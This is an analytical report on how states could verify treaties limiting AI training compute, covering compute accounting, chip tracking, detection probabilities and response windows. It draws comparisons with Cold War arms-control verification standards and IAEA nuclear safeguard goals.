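# Detection Probability and Deterrence in Verifying Limits on AI Computing Power

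## Agreements that limit AI compute and what it means to detect a violation

Developing the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, or "compute". Some researchers and campaigners therefore want states to agree to limit how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model. Some of them fear that people will lose control of very capable systems, while others fear that such systems would help terrorists build weapons or upset the balance between great powers.

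A state that agrees to limit its AI compute will want to know whether its rivals are also complying. In arms control, checking this is called verification. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the situation without verification to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to cheat, so neither cooperates. Even imperfect verification can change this if it makes detection likely enough, and early enough, that cheating is no longer attractive. A small body of statistical and game-theoretic work tries to estimate how likely and how early detection would be.

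### Why chips, and what the limits might be

AI chips are specialised processors, usually housed in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that inspectors can account for the use of chips with less intrusion than for other things negotiators could try to limit, such as electricity, data or algorithms. This is because electricity has many harmless uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any physical space.

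Violations are also easier to detect because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector with access to those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre, but chips bought before the agreement would be harder to track.

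Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. They measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training compute of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If developers get 40% of that in practice, 1,000 H100s need about a month to complete 10²⁴ FLOP.

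Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same line in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race for superhuman AI, and they have drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the banned scale.

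Koopmanschap and Barten list looser proposals, with bans that start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of these proposals also cap the speed of computation at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the peak speed of about 10,000 or 100,000 H100s. The threshold matters a good deal for verification because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months, and 100,000 chips are much harder to lose track of than 1,000. Baker and colleagues also consider rules that don't limit the amount of compute, such as duties to test a model before wide release or to halt work on one whose risks nobody can manage. Much of the inspectors' work would stay the same, since in each case they have to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips.

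All of these are proposals. As of early December 2026, no treaty that limits AI compute is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on unspecified safety guardrails. These commitments concern talks and conduct, and no cap on chips or training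 runs has been reported. Export controls do limit China's supply of chips, but the United States imposed them alone.

### What an inspector can observe

In this report, the inspector is the state or international body that checks compliance, whether by visits or any other means. The inspected state first declares which large clusters of chips it has, who owns them and what they do. The inspector then tries to establish whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

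Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by the access each requires. An inspector needs no permission to study satellite images, customs data and large payments, to estimate power consumption from outside, or to listen to whistleblowers. Visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the consent of the inspected state. Chips that report their own location or use require rules that bind the manufacturers.

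The most straightforward evidence is a count of chips from an on-site visit. Records of how the chips were used are usually checked by compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a data centre can provide with the chip-hours an inspector can account for. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The inspector confirms how 6.9 million of them were used, for instance by re-running samples of the declared work on a machine that both sides trust. The remaining 300,000 chip-hours are enough for about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. If the same gap appeared three months in a row, the total unexplained compute would be enough for a violation.

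Researchers disagree about how much of this could work now. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to find ways around the technical checks until research advances substantially, and see whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as the most readily available methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more hopeful about the near term because they think physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet, though a suspicious government would be especially reluctant to grant that access.

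### Three kinds of violation

A covert project is a hidden AI programme that violates the agreement. It needs chips, which a state can supply in three ways.

A violator can put declared chips to forbidden use. Counting the chips or photographing a known building by satellite won't reveal this, because the chips stay where they belong. Inspectors have to look at records of use, and Baker and colleagues break that job into several questions: whether the declared work took place, whether the chips did anything else, and whether the work, even if honestly declared, was allowed. Re-running samples of the work helps check whether the declaration is true, while power meters and devices that intercept traffic between chips help show whether it is complete.

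A party to the agreement can remove declared chips from the monitored site. Counting the chips is the most important way to detect this. The inspector can compare the chips on site with a list of those that should be there, using random sampling when there are too many to check one by one. Cameras cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart recommend establishing where the chips are at one moment and then keeping them under watch.

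A state can also use chips that it never declared. This is harder to detect because the inspector has no list to compare against. Monitoring factories and trade can help track new chips, but for chips already in private hands when the agreement begins, the inspector depends on sales records, satellite images, power data and human sources. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 H100e. They cite a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten allow that intelligence agencies may do better. But these results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is trying to hide one, they do not think an inspector could rule out secret sites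 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

Diversion covers both removing chips and not declaring them, since either way the chips end up outside the monitored stock. Forbidden use of declared chips is a separate problem that requires different mathematics.

A strong check on one route to a violation does little good if another route is poorly checked. Suppose an inspector would detect forbidden use with a probability of 95%, removal of chips with 90% and undeclared chips with 40%. A state that knows this will use undeclared chips, so the regime's overall detection probability is about 40%. Baker and colleagues make this point but add that a state might also spread its violation over several routes and stay below the detection threshold on each. They suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold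 for each check at half of the amount that matters overall.

### What "90% detection" leaves out

Detection probability is the chance that the inspector finds a violation of a stated size within a stated time. False-alarm probability is the chance that the same check signals a violation when there is none. In symbols, for a violation of *m* chips and a period *t*:

detection probability = P(alarm by time *t*, given that *m* chips are missing)

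false-alarm probability = P(alarm by time *t*, given that no chips are missing)

An invented example shows why a detection probability is meaningless without the details that go with it. A state declares one million chips. Once a year, an inspector estimates how many are really there, with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 10,000 chips. The inspector raises an alarm if the estimate is at least 16,500 chips below the declaration. The last row of the table uses a different rule, which triggers an alarm much more easily.

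| Alarm rule | Chips missing | Period | Detection probability | False-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate at least 16,500 short | 30,000 | One annual count | 91% | 5% |
| Estimate at least 16,500 short | 10,000 | One annual count | 26% | 5% |
| Estimate at least 16,500 short | 10,000 | Eight annual counts | 91% | 33% |
| Estimate less than 2,800 above the declaration | 10,000 | One annual count | 90% | 61% |

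An official could claim "90% detection" from three of these four rows. In the first row, the claim holds only for a theft three times as large as in the others. In the third, detection takes eight years, during which an honest state has a one-in-three chance of facing at least one false accusation. This row also assumes that each year's error is independent of the last, and an inspector who makes the same mistake every year gains much less from counting again. In the fourth, the inspector reaches a high detection probability by accusing nearly everyone, without any improvement in the measuring equipment.

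The second row is the most worrying. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A violation involving 10,000 chips out of a million is small in relative terms, but by the earlier arithmetic those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

### From detection to deterrence

An inspector who detects a real violation may still not know who is responsible. A company may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer may have misled the firm that rented out the chips. Working out who is responsible is called attribution. Baker and colleagues propose to make it easier by requiring governments to report violations. A host government should normally spot a violation on its own territory before a foreign inspector does, so failing to report it would count against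 that government.

Somebody then has to act on the finding. Baker and colleagues describe responses to ambiguous findings that escalate from requests for clarification to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. For serious violations, the options include sanctions, a matching breach by the other side and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack. The body that detects a violation need not be the one that responds. In nuclear non-proliferation, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

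Deterrence, by contrast, aims to stop a state before it cheats. It can work through punishment, which threatens the state with consequences afterwards, or through denial, which makes cheating unlikely to succeed. The two differ in how soon inspectors must detect a violation. Wasil and colleagues want warning that is reliable and "early", meaning before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. The American standard of "effective verification" also depends on whether there is still time to respond.

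Breakout means reaching the forbidden capability before others can respond. The response window runs from the start of a violation to the last moment when others can begin a response that still denies the violator its benefit. If a covert training run takes ten months, and other states need two months to agree on a response and stop the run, the window is eight months. An inspector with a 90% chance of detecting the run within a year may be of little use for denial if most of that chance falls in the last four months. An inspector with a 60% chance of detecting it within six months would be more useful. States that rely on punishment can find out later, provided the covert project has not by then made the offender too strong to punish.

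## The "effective verification" standard and militarily significant violations

Since the 1970s, American officials have judged arms control treaties by whether the United States could detect a serious violation in time to respond. None of their definitions requires certainty or gives a percentage. The strictness of the standard depends on which violations count as serious and what the United States could do about them.

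### "Adequate" verification in the SALT years

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and signed agreements in 1972 and 1979. Neither side let the other's inspectors in, so each relied on its own satellites, radars and listening stations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), officials at the time called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

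The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists five verbal grades of confidence, running from high through moderate to very low, and refers to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's July 1979 Senate testimony. It also separates monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, which includes deciding how much a finding matters and what to do about it. By this definition, verification always involves political judgment, even when better satellites improve monitoring.

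In the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University defined verification as adequate if timely discovery was likely enough to deter a significant violation. They argued that to build a new type of missile, the Soviet Union would have to conceal four stages of work, which were development, testing, production and deployment. They calculated that if the United States had only a 50% chance of detecting each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%, giving a detection probability of about 94%. They thought that the true chance at each stage was much better than 50%, and that a major weapons programme took at least ten years, which left plenty of time for a warning.

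The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, but a state that conceals its tests well probably conceals its factories well too. It also counts discovery at any stage as a success. If discovery at deployment comes too late for a response, only three stages count and the figure drops to 87.5%. A state that hides weapons it already owns can skip development and testing. Milburn and Watman replied that producing and deploying existing weapons is conspicuous as well, but that argument is weaker for anything that has already left the factory.

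### Nitze's test

The Reagan administration considered the SALT standard too lenient. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it ignored such violations. They promised "effective verification" instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, this meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to counter them, as well as lesser violations that might call for a political response.

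The best-known definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, who defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate in 1988. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Nitze said that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should discover this early enough for an effective response, which would "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". *Presidential Report to the Congress*, by the physicist David Hafemeister, reproduces Nitze's wording from a 1992 Senate report.

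At the 1992 hearings on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and extended it to lesser violations. He said the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations", even if these posed no immediate danger to it.

Nitze's version is easier to examine in symbols. Suppose that a violation of size *m* begins on day zero and that the inspector detects it after a time *D*, which is partly a matter of luck. *W* is the length of the response window. A treaty passes if

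P(*D* ≤ *W*, given a violation of size *m*) ≥ *p*, for every *m* ≥ *m\**

where *m\** is the smallest militarily significant violation and *p* is the required detection probability. Nitze gave no number for *m\**, *W* or *p*. On *p*, the closest he came was to tell senators that the INF Treaty offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

### What each part of the test requires

A militarily significant violation is one that might undermine the security of the other parties, so *m\** depends on both sides' forces. A hundred hidden warheads add less than 2% to an arsenal of 6,000, the limit under START, but more than 6% to an arsenal of 1,550. In the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, critics of the later treaty of that name therefore argued that verification has to improve as arsenals shrink. An exchange model can quantify significance by simulating a nuclear attack and calculating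 how many of the victim's weapons survive. According to Hafemeister, the Senate committee ran such a model for START with and without Soviet violations. The difference in surviving forces between the two cases measures the significance of the violations.

Officials used "detection" to mean much less than proof. Nitze spoke of a real prospect of getting "some indication" of a hidden force. Milburn and Watman rejected the criminal court's standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt and wanted the United States to act on suspicion, first by asking the Soviets for an explanation. The Soviet reply would also count as evidence. Such a low standard produces more false alarms, and Nitze's test sets no limit on them.

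Whether inspectors detect a violation in time depends partly on how quickly the other side can respond. Suppose a violation would benefit the violator after 24 months, and inspectors visit every six months, each time with an independent 50% chance of finding it. If the other side needs five months to respond, inspectors must find the violation within 19 months. They make three visits in that time, so the probability of timely detection is 87.5%. If the response takes 13 months, inspectors have only 11 months and one visit, and the probability drops to 50%, even though they are equally good at finding violations. A government could therefore improve verification, in Nitze's sense, by preparing its response in advance.

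An effective response to a violation requires will as well as means. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed that the United States lacked one or the other, and some concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain however closely it monitored compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* criticized Washington for failing to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961 and called for penalties to be set in advance. The Congressional Research Service points out that a finding that a treaty is verifiable doesn't establish whether the United States would respond to a given violation.

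Denying the benefit is the most demanding part. The SALT standard referred to offsetting a threat, which a country can do by building more weapons of its own. This makes the cheater's gain worth less but doesn't take it away. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) paraphrases Nitze as requiring detection before the cheating party gains a strategic advantage, so that neither side feels tempted to try breakout. Matching the cheater meets this requirement only if it happens quickly enough. With AI, matching would presumably mean resuming one's own forbidden training, which might restore the balance between two states but would also end the agreed limit.

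### The INF Treaty: hidden missiles that nobody could test

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union could hide missiles. In a December 1987 speech, included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he said that only inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal could offer hope of a guarantee. The United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that access on its own territory. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. Nitze told senators in January 1988 that the Soviets could keep a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability" (Belcher, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, 1988). William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly testified that a state could hide one weapon or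 several, but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

The Soviets declared 650 SS-20s, their main missile of this class. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's fiercest opponent, thought they might be hiding several hundred more. According to press reports in the CIA file, American estimates varied widely. Before the declaration, the CIA and the State Department estimated 550 to 600, which they later raised to about 700. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. A draft of the joint intelligence estimate settled on 950, and the *New York City Tribune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pentagon leaders had pressed the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower its number.

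An extra 300 SS-20s, with three warheads each, would have carried 900 warheads, more than the 856 that the United States gave up under the whole treaty by Hafemeister's figures. The administration did not claim that its satellites could find the disputed missiles. It relied on the argument about testing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told senators that missiles from a hidden stock would soon lose their military value. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

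That argument carries over poorly to AI chips. Missiles that are never flight-tested become unreliable, but the owner of a hidden data centre can train and test a model without any event that foreign sensors would detect. The site does need electricity, and the hidden chips lose some value over time as they fall behind newer ones. For AI, *m\** has to be based on what the hidden chips could compute before they fall behind.

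The treaty's later record also shows that the number of violations is a poor measure of their military significance. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty. An official report to Congress in March 1993 listed six Soviet violations, including two missiles left at the wrong base and ten days in which the Soviets refused to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister judges that none was militarily significant and attributes most of them to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

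A seventh case was more serious. In early 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty banned. The Soviets had supplied 72 of them without declaring them. They had declared and destroyed 239 others, so almost a quarter of the known SS-23s had gone undeclared. American monitoring had not detected the missiles, and the United States learned of them because the East German government announced that it was getting rid of its own. The Soviets said that they had made the transfers before the treaty took effect, and American negotiators had avoided asking about missiles shared with allies, partly because West Germany had some too. The United States called the case a probable violation and pressed for the missiles to be destroyed, but it refused to delay START over the issue.

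### START and the Moscow Treaty

START, signed in 1991, limited US and Soviet long-range weapons without banning them. A limit is harder to verify than a ban, because inspectors who find a permitted type of missile still have to establish whether it puts the country over the limit. The negotiators therefore added many more checks, including inspections of suspect sites, random short-notice counts of the warheads on deployed missiles and an exchange of data from test flights. In Congress, the Senate Intelligence Committee shared the work of judging these checks. Boren (1992) told the Senate in *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* that the committee's members had voted unanimously to issue a report on how well US intelligence could monitor the treaty.

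The Senate also wanted to know whether past violations had mattered, so it made its consent to START conditional on a presidential report comparing the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The report disappointed Hafemeister, who had helped draft the condition. The administration dropped "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the title, and it gave four pages to violations of the INF Treaty but only a fifth of a page to their net effect. Hafemeister was not a neutral reader, but the page counts suggest that officials found it easier to list violations than to assess their military significance.

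The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia lowered the ceilings on deployed warheads but had no verification provisions of its own. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that only wrote down reductions each had already announced. He said the United States would not need to respond even if Russia failed to reduce, because it no longer based the size of its forces on Russia's. If no feasible violation would be militarily significant, a treaty can meet Nitze's test without inspections.

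### New START: when cheating would not help

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller (2010), used Nitze's terms when she told senators that the State Department had assessed whether the United States could detect preparations for breakout, or significant cheating, well before either became a threat. She added that Russia had kept to START's central limits throughout that treaty's life.

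The assessment relied heavily on American weapons. In the part that The Washington Times (2010) obtained, the State Department concluded that Russian cheating would have "little effect if any on the assured second-strike capabilities" of the United States, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States could also respond by quickly "upload[ing]" large numbers of stored warheads onto its missiles and bombers.

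The Pentagon agreed. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to senators that he and the top military leadership had concluded that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating", the Associated Press (2010) reported. According to a fuller version of the story carried by Fox News (2015), the responses Gates had in mind included putting submarines and bombers on higher alert and arming them with extra warheads. The intelligence agencies gave the Senate their own classified estimate of what they could monitor.

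The critics attacked both the inspections and the definition of significance. Paula DeSutter, who had been the State Department's assistant secretary for verification under George W. Bush, argued in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010) that the treaty was much less verifiable than START, that the United States would know less about Russian missiles, and that cheating was more dangerous while American missile defences were weak. Other critics, writing for the Heritage Foundation, objected that an assured second strike was too low a standard, and asked whether American forces would stay flexible and resilient enough to remain credible over the long term. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) made the possibility of rapid breakout its main complaint.

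The objection to the second-strike criterion seems logically sound, whatever the treaty's merits. American submarines at sea would survive almost any increase in Russian warheads, so if their survival is the measure of significance, *m\** is so large that even poor inspections would pass. Gates's conclusion may well have been correct, but it depended largely on the submarines' ability to survive.

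The Senate approved New START 71 to 26 in December 2010. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so no treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals.

### Do small violations matter?

People who accept that some small violations will go undetected argue that a state signs a treaty for security, so a violation that leaves its security intact does it little harm. The Arms Control Association (2010) took this view of New START, and Daryl Kimball, its director, argued in The Moscow Times that Russia would gain no strategic advantage by cheating on the central limits. Inspections also have a drawback, because each added right of access applies to both sides. Nitze stopped short of inspections anywhere at any time for this reason. And opponents of a treaty can always ask for more verification. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research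 institute, Allan Krass wrote that it had never been clear how far worries about verification reflected a real wish for enforceable agreements and how far they were a convenient way to prevent agreement.

The opposing camp treats a small violation as evidence about the violator. An invented example shows the logic of James Baker's "patterns". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state is planning breakout. Each year, a state with such plans has an 80% chance of committing a minor violation, compared with 20% for a law-abiding but careless state. After one year with a violation, the probability that the state is planning breakout rises from 10% to about 31%. After three consecutive years with violations, it reaches about 88%, even though no single violation was militarily significant.

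The result depends heavily on how careless an honest state would be. If an honest state had a 60% chance of a minor violation each year, three years with violations would raise the probability only to 21%. Treaties with complicated procedures, such as the INF Treaty, produce many innocent breaches, which are weak evidence of intent. The argument therefore works best for violations that are hard to commit by accident. A few hundred AI chips in an unregistered building would be much stronger evidence than a misfiled notice about a training run, even if the chips could not train anything dangerous.

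Critics of New START also make a political argument. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, complains that the treaty's supporters called it important when they wanted the Senate's approval and then played down Russia's suspension of it: "If the treaties are important, then so are violations." The point about consistency is fair, but a treaty can be valuable as a whole without every clause being equally valuable, and the critics still have to explain what a government should do about a violation that does it no harm. At the INF hearings, Max Kampelman, a senior American arms negotiator, suggested a response commensurate with the cheating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*. Under such a rule, a government can take a minor violation seriously without withdrawing from the treaty.

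### Who decides what is significant?

In the United States, intelligence agencies report what they can see, and political leaders decide whether it is a violation and whether it matters. They often disagree. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the radar among the most serious militarily significant violations. Hafemeister calls it a clear violation but one of no military significance, because it could not help shoot down American missiles.

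Sometimes officials could not agree whether a violation had happened. In 1987 an American committee had to decide whether Soviet underground nuclear tests had exceeded a 150-kiloton limit. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that the agencies split three to three. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation. The accusation rested on an error in converting seismic readings to explosive yield, and George H. W. Bush withdrew it in 1990, after the United States took measurements at the Soviet test site. Hafemeister believes politics influenced the original decision, because the charge relieved pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban.

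Two governments that look at the same science can also want different amounts of checking. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by making a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

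A Chinese inspector who applied Nitze's wording to AI might reach a different verdict from an American one, even with identical data. The United States could worry less about violations of New START because it had spare warheads to upload. The counterpart in an AI agreement is spare computing power. A state with many idle chips could quickly restart its own training after finding a violation, but one with few chips would need longer to catch up and so would have to detect the violation earlier. Because American export controls limit China's supply of chips, Beijing might reasonably ask for closer inspection of the United States than Washington thinks necessary.

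A multilateral inspector has no forces of its own against which to measure a violation's significance. The arms control analysts Ankit Panda and James McKeon warn that writers on AI tend to conflate two kinds of nuclear verification. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency's task as timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from civilian programmes. In arms control between states, the parties themselves judge whether what they observe complies with the negotiated limits. An international AI agency would probably need a fixed quantity of chips or FLOP as its threshold, whereas Washington and Beijing could each decide privately what would alarm them.

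Private judgments about which violations are significant are risky when the stakes are high. Panda and McKeon observe that governments find it harder to set worst cases aside the more consequential a technology is. With AI, these include superintelligence beyond anyone's control and a rival crossing a key threshold first. They advise against building verification around such fears. Under Nitze's test, worst-case thinking pushes *m\** towards zero, so no inspection system can pass. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues shows why breaking a legal limit must be distinguished from committing a militarily significant violation. A 17th H100e outside monitored sites would break the treaty, but 17 H100e would still need years to complete a banned training run. A government that treated them as a military threat would be permanently alarmed.

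Daley's model agreement would oblige the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute, and to agree in advance which breaches count as significant and what follows from them. This would make it harder for either government to redefine significance once it has found a possible breach. He warns, though, that some nuclear agreements relied partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The New START judgment, for example, depended on submarines that would survive whatever Russia did. It isn't obvious what would offer similar protection after a rival's covert AI project succeeded.

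The parties would also need a limit precise enough for a violation to be identified. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn broad AI goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The twelve-person team, which includes Chinese researchers, wrote the paper for the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on international cooperation on AI safety. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements will take further research and testing. A pledge to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP would give inspectors something to measure, unlike the reported pledge at the Shenzhen summit in November to maintain unspecified guardrails.

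## Numerical detection goals in nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

Nitze's test did not specify the size of a serious violation, the time allowed to find it or the required probability of finding it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has chosen a value for each in its checks on civilian nuclear material, which it calls safeguards. Test-ban monitors also use explicit probabilities, while the American and Soviet missile treaties set a number of inspection visits per year.

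### A quantity, a deadline and a probability

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium needs further processing before use in a weapon, so the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235.

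The timeliness goal is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. It depends on the conversion time, which is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The table combines the quantities with the conversion times and timeliness goals that the IAEA published in its 2001 glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
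|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA may allow itself longer in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

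To decide how many items to check, planners also need a detection probability. In 2001 the IAEA used 90% as its "high" level and 20% as its "low" level, and usually set the false-alarm probability at 5% or less. The 2022 edition adds a "medium" level of 50% and gives 1% as an example of a false-alarm probability. For a store of separated plutonium checked at the high level, the goals would ideally combine like this:

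P(detection within one month, given that 8 kg or more is missing) ≥ 90%

P(alarm, given that nothing is missing) ≤ 5%

The IAEA uses a full inventory, usually once a year, to detect material that a state removed a little at a time, and more frequent partial checks to detect the sudden removal of a whole significant quantity. The speed of detection matters as much as its probability. Twelve independent monthly checks, each with the low detection probability of 20%, would find a lasting shortage with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. But the chance of finding it in the first month would be only 20%, and a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days.

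The planned detection probability can also be higher than the real one. Inspectors have to pick a falsified item and then recognise it as false. If they have a 90% chance of picking one and an 80% chance of recognising it with their instruments, the detection probability is 72%. For this reason, the IAEA warns in its glossary that a 90% sampling plan doesn't guarantee 90% detection.

The percentages cover only the counting and measuring of material. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA said it had no satisfactory way to calculate how much its cameras and seals added, so it could not give an overall detection probability for a typical plant. It has not put a number on deterrence either, and the IAEA describes deterrence in its 2022 glossary as "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects deterrence to increase with the ability to detect.

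### Where the numbers came from

A group of technical experts that advises the IAEA proposed the goals in 1977. Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) reports that the group described its figures as provisional planning guidelines rather than requirements. The IAEA wrote in its booklet that nobody could deduce the figures from "physical or technical axioms" and that they also had to depend on policy.

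The quantities have the strongest technical basis. The IAEA took the 8 kg and 25 kg figures from a 1967 United Nations report on nuclear weapons, which estimated how much material a single bomb would need. But the decision to look for one bomb's worth was political. It made sense for states without bombs, since the first one would change their position completely. The IAEA noted that in a state with a nuclear arsenal, one significant quantity would have little political or military meaning. A significant quantity therefore measures what a state could build, not whether the result would upset the military balance, which was Nitze's concern.

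The deadlines began as engineering estimates, which the IAEA then adjusted to what was practical for plants. To take a full inventory of a plant that processes plutonium, the operator has to stop production and clean out the equipment, which often takes longer than the 7 to 10 days the deadline would allow. The IAEA considered four such inventories a year the practical maximum, and most operators resisted more than one or two. In the early 1980s it aimed to detect missing plutonium and highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks, with the help of partial inventories, but by 2001 the goal was a month.

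Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, accepts the conversion time for metal. By his estimate, American scientists took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore finds the one-month deadline for detection puzzling. He also argues that even a deadline equal to the conversion time would be far too late for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff would not have time to write a report, let alone get it to the UN Security Council. If conversion takes ten days and a response takes two months, the response would come too late even if the diversion were detected immediately. Safeguards on separated plutonium can then hardly deter by denial, whatever their detection probability, and have to rely mostly on the threat of punishment.

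The percentages are the most arbitrary of the goals, because no property of plutonium makes 90% a better figure than 80%. The IAEA wanted a probability high enough to deter a state and reassure the others, but admitted that it could not know how a government would perceive the risk or what penalties would follow. It could worry less about the 5% false-alarm probability because inspectors look for innocent explanations before they accuse anyone, so a false accusation is much less likely than a false alarm.

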